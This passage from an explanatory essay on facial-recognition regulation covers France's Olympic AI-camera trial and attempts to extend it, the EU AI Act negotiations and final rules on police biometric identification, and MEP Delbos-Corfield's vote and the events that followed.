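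The evaluators found no evidence for or against a chilling effect. In a survey they commissioned of 1,005 people, 81% favoured AI cameras that detect risky situations without recognising anyone, and some 62% also expected AI to make general surveillance commonplace. Only one person in five claimed to know precisely what the trial was, and people who had not heard of the cameras could not have stayed away because of them. The law also limited the trial to sporting, recreational and cultural events. Because this excluded demonstrations, the trial could not test the signatories' fear, which was largely about political expression.

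Some of the staff who had worked with the system already wanted uses that its opponents had feared. One police officer thought the software might be useful when a protest march suddenly changes direction. An RATP agent wanted to find unlicensed street vendors, and SNCF operators suggested an automatic search for individuals in real time. None of this happened during the trial, and the committee found no use outside the law.

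### Attempts to bring the trial back

In September 2024 the prefect of police told deputies that he personally strongly favoured a renewal. Parliament then added an extension to a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel struck it out because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a later submission to the court. The court ruled on procedure and did not decide whether a properly adopted extension would be lawful.

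The trial had already expired on 31 March. Without a law authorising it, a town could not use such software on its street cameras even to catch people dumping rubbish, an example the CNIL (2024) had given. The evaluators had heard that some local authorities were continuing to use it anyway.

A Sénat report found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or dropping it, and gave several reasons to prolong the trial. The next attempt to extend it came in Article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which set a new end date of 31 December 2027, two years before those Games. A speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale defended the date, saying that the first trial had been too rushed and that an experiment should not go on forever. Both points are reasonable, but on that reasoning the extension has little to do with the Olympics.

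In December 2025, *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) proposed ending the new trial a year earlier. *Amendement N° 247* (Nosbé, Kerbrat and colleagues, 2025) proposed deleting the article. Both amendments to the extension failed, more than eight months after the original trial had expired.

The letter's prediction that France would set a European precedent is harder to judge. The Netherlands adopted a temporary legal framework for such cameras in 2023, but the evaluators did not suggest that the Dutch were following France. The signatories have a better case within France, because politicians there twice tried to extend a power that the government had justified by the exceptional demands of the Paris Games.

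## December 2023 onwards: the final deal on facial recognition and her reaction

In the last round of the trilogue in December 2023, Parliament asked for a ban on live facial recognition in public places but agreed to allow it under a list of conditions. Delbos-Corfield, who had called for a full ban, still voted for the law.

### How Parliament lost the ban

The round began on Wednesday 6 December. The first session lasted 22 hours and dealt mostly with foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. By Friday the main dispute was over police use of remote biometric identification. Parliament still wanted a ban and the Council wanted more freedom, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*.

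The German news site netzpolitik.org published the text the Council put forward during the talks. *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning's article on the site, explained that governments wanted live identification for three purposes and also wanted police to be able to sort people by race, religion or political opinion where this had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. They would accept a ban on emotion recognition only at work and in education. They proposed that searches of recorded footage follow the ordinary high-risk rules, with a duty to notify the authorities.

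Parliament's side was divided. Henning, citing reports from the talks, wrote that the liberal co-rapporteur Dragoş Tudorache supported the Council's demands at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain, the country chairing the Council. Brando Benifei, the other co-rapporteur and also a Social Democrat, opposed the demands. Parliament's negotiators eventually answered with their own list, which contained more prohibitions.

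Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, said the negotiators had agreed to allow live scanning of faces with safeguards and exemptions (Fortune, 2023). In return, Parliament obtained several bans that the Commission had not proposed. *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*, published by Biometric Update, lists bans on sorting people by sensitive characteristics, on collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage, and on emotion recognition at work and in education.

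These gains were uneven. The Council's own draft included the ban on collecting face images, so Parliament probably conceded little to get it. The Council got almost exactly what it wanted on emotion recognition, and police may still use purported lie-detection software. The ban on sorting people looks like a real win, but Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* warned that police would still be able to categorise people in camera footage by skin colour.

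### What police may do live

Under the final Article 5, police may not use live identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

1. finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or searching for missing people;
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
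3. locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence on a list annexed to the Act, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The law therefore allows facial recognition in searches for missing children, the EPP's best example, and for missing adults. The terrorism exception is looser than it first appears, because a threat to life has to be imminent but a terrorist attack only has to be foreseeable. A government could call an attack foreseeable for months.

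The suspect exception became much narrower. The Commission's list had 32 kinds of offence, the Council's trilogue draft had 19 and the final Act has 16. Fraud and product piracy were dropped. So were computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods, which the Council had still wanted in December. The Act still covers terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. The four-year threshold applies to the maximum sentence, so fairly minor drug dealing would meet it in many countries.

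If police want to use live identification to find a murder suspect they expect to pass through a main station, their country must already have a law that allows it for this purpose and this offence. The force must have assessed the system's effect on fundamental rights and registered it in a non-public part of an EU database. It then asks a judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, to approve this particular use. The judge must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit when and where it takes place and whom it targets.

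The police may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting. They may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based on a match alone. They must report each use to the national market surveillance and data protection authorities, and the Commission publishes yearly figures.

In an emergency the police may start using facial recognition without approval, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they have to stop at once and delete the data and results. The Council's draft gave them 48 hours and would also have let them postpone the rights assessment, whereas the final Act lets them postpone only the registration.

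Even if a police force follows all of this, two weaknesses remain. The Act sets no maximum length for a watchlist, so a judge can approve a long one, which produces more false alerts than a short one. The Act also requires two people to check each match before anyone acts on it, but a country can exempt its police if it considers the requirement disproportionate, even though a mistake by police could lead to an arrest.

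### The three versions compared

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use by police | Banned, three exceptions | Banned | Banned, three exceptions |
| Offences that justify a search for a suspect | 32 kinds, maximum sentence of at least three years | None | 16 kinds, maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Approval | Judge or independent authority | Not applicable | Judge or independent authority |
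| Emergency | Approval during or after use | Not applicable | Request within 24 hours |
| Rights assessment by police before use | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Live use by private companies | Outside the ban | Banned | Outside the ban |
| Searches of recordings by police | High-risk, no approval needed | Banned unless a judge approves a search over a serious crime | High-risk, approval needed with an exemption |

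The final Act keeps the Commission's structure for live identification, with tighter conditions, and almost nothing of Parliament's position on it survived. Parliament lost completely on private companies. This attracted less attention than the police exceptions, although a shopping centre can scan far more faces in a year than a police force can with a warrant for one afternoon.

### The argument over recordings

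Parliament's best chance of a lasting gain was in the rules on recorded footage. When the negotiators announced the deal, they said police could search recordings only for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. That limit disappeared during the several weeks officials spent turning the political agreement into legal text.

Svenja Hahn, the liberal shadow rapporteur, called it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency had let the text depart from the agreement on crucial points, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024). In Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*, she described the result as a loophole that let police search recordings without a court's approval. Reclaim Your Face said that Spanish negotiators had promised to change nothing of substance after 8 December, and that France had reportedly led the push for changes. In a later question, *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence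 artificielle*, the left-wing deputy Ugo Bernalicis cited a report by the investigative outlet Disclose that the French government had worked secretly in 2023 to get real-time biometric recognition in public places into the Act.

The final rule on searching recordings is in Article 26, outside the list of prohibitions. Police who search recordings for a suspected or convicted person need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval for the first identification of a potential suspect if they start from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The offence does not have to be serious. The Act forbids untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person.

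Hahn was right that police can avoid a court. In a press release, the European Parliament said that retrospective use requires "judicial authorisation", omitting the administrative route and the exemption. Still, the exemption is easier to defend than it sounds, because it covers looking up a robber's face in a police database. Police need approval to follow a known suspect through weeks of a city's footage.

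The loss of the seriousness test matters more, particularly to demonstrators. If someone breaks a window during a march, the police have an offence to investigate and a recording of everybody who was there. They are not allowed to simply identify the whole crowd, but they can try to identify anyone they can connect to the broken window.

### How Delbos-Corfield voted

The two lead committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) records Delbos-Corfield among those in favour, and she is not among the members who later corrected their votes.

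She did not speak or submit a written statement in the debate the day before, and she does not appear to have commented publicly on the deal in English or French.

Her group did comment, and in its press release (Greens/EFA, 2024) Sergey Lagodinsky said that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust", but that the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal. The European Parliament's record of the plenary debate shows him saying more bluntly that the law was weaker than Parliament had wished and that the group would have loved a complete ban, but that this was much better than no regulation at all. Kim van Sparrentak said she was proud of the limits on facial recognition but would have wanted bans "closing every loophole".

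Of the 64 Greens/EFA members who voted, 58 supported the law and six opposed it. Four of the six were the group's Pirates, including Patrick Breyer and Marcel Kolaja. The other two, Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême, were French Greens like Delbos-Corfield. So she could have voted no without being alone in her group or among the French Greens, and the majority was large enough that the law would still have passed.

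Her vote is weak evidence of what she thought about Article 5, because the Act also covered hiring software, welfare decisions and large AI models. Her 2020 amendments raised concerns about discriminatory data, which gave her a good reason to want those parts. She may have reasoned as Lagodinsky did, or followed her group's negotiators on a file that was not hers. The vote does show that, unlike Breyer, she did not treat the exceptions as a reason to reject the law.

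### Did the Act restrict surveillance or legitimise it?

Commentators disagreed on whether the EU had passed a ban. When the Council gave its final approval in May 2024, the trade publication Biometric Update ran the headline *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light for AI*. Five months earlier, Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International had said in the press release *EU* that the institutions had "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance" in 27 countries.

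Hakobyan argued that no safeguards can prevent the harm, and cited Amnesty's research in New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. That research is evidence that facial recognition can harm people, but it doesn't show how well the Act's safeguards would work, because they don't apply in any of those places.

Breyer told Parliament that the law meticulously regulates how to introduce a high-tech surveillance state instead of protecting people from one. Reclaim Your Face likewise objected that the EU was, for the first time, setting conditions for using these systems. The worry is that a minister who wants the cameras can now present a national bill as the careful application of European law, without having to defend using them at all.

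Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan independent, doubted that governments would respect the conditions. She said that Spain had already spied on Catalans with Pegasus and that the EU's institutions had been indifferent. Delbos-Corfield had voiced similar distrust of the Hungarian government.

On the other side, the liberal negotiator Melchior wrote in *AI Act* that Parliament had closed the Commission's loopholes, so that police must have a mandate and cannot spy on everyone indiscriminately. This gives Parliament too much credit, because the Commission's draft already required prior approval and ruled out leaving the cameras on just in case. Parliament's negotiators can fairly claim credit for the rights assessment and some control over searches of recordings.

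An EU directive of 2016 already allowed police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, so Lagodinsky's comparison with having no regulation also needs qualifying. But that rule is general, and each force and national regulator could interpret it in its own way. The Act made the rules more specific by adding a list of offences, a deadline and a duty to report.

The best answer to Breyer is that the Act does not itself allow police to use live identification, and a country must first pass a law permitting it. Where a country passes no such law, the ban is complete, and countries can also adopt stricter rules than the Act's. Campaigners could therefore still seek a full ban in each of the 27 member states, but to cover the whole EU they would have to succeed in all of them and defend the ban after each election or attack.

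### Since the ban began to apply

Delbos-Corfield left Parliament in July 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force on 1 August. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices that week, but they do not bind the courts.

In November 2024 seventeen MEPs, including her former colleagues van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky, asked the Commission about facial recognition outside schools. In *Clarification of Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act regarding the deployment* (Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues, 2024), they asked whether a government could escape the safeguards by invoking national security. The Act leaves this gap because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and preventing a terrorist attack can be described as either policing or national security.

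An early test of the Act's limits came in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament passed a law banning Pride marches and letting police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending is a petty offence punishable by a fine. It is not on the Act's list of offences and falls far below the four-year threshold. Rights groups argued that the law breached Article 5, but that depends largely on when police match the faces. Article 5 forbids them to do so during the march but does not apply to matching from recordings days later.

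This was close to what Delbos-Corfield had warned about in her conversation with Laurence Meyer. Budapest Pride still went ahead in June 2025, with a record turnout. But people who defy a famous ban in very large numbers may not be typical, and a small demonstration in a provincial town would be a better test of whether cameras keep people at home.

The EU has since amended the Act through the "AI Omnibus", a package meant to simplify the rules. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 and approved the final deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules on* that the package adds a ban on software that makes fake nude images of people without their consent, but she mentions no change to the exceptions for live facial recognition. Greens/EFA and the Left said that the EU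 had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all.

The package also postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. One of them requires police to get approval for searching recordings, the only safeguard on stored footage that Parliament managed to keep.
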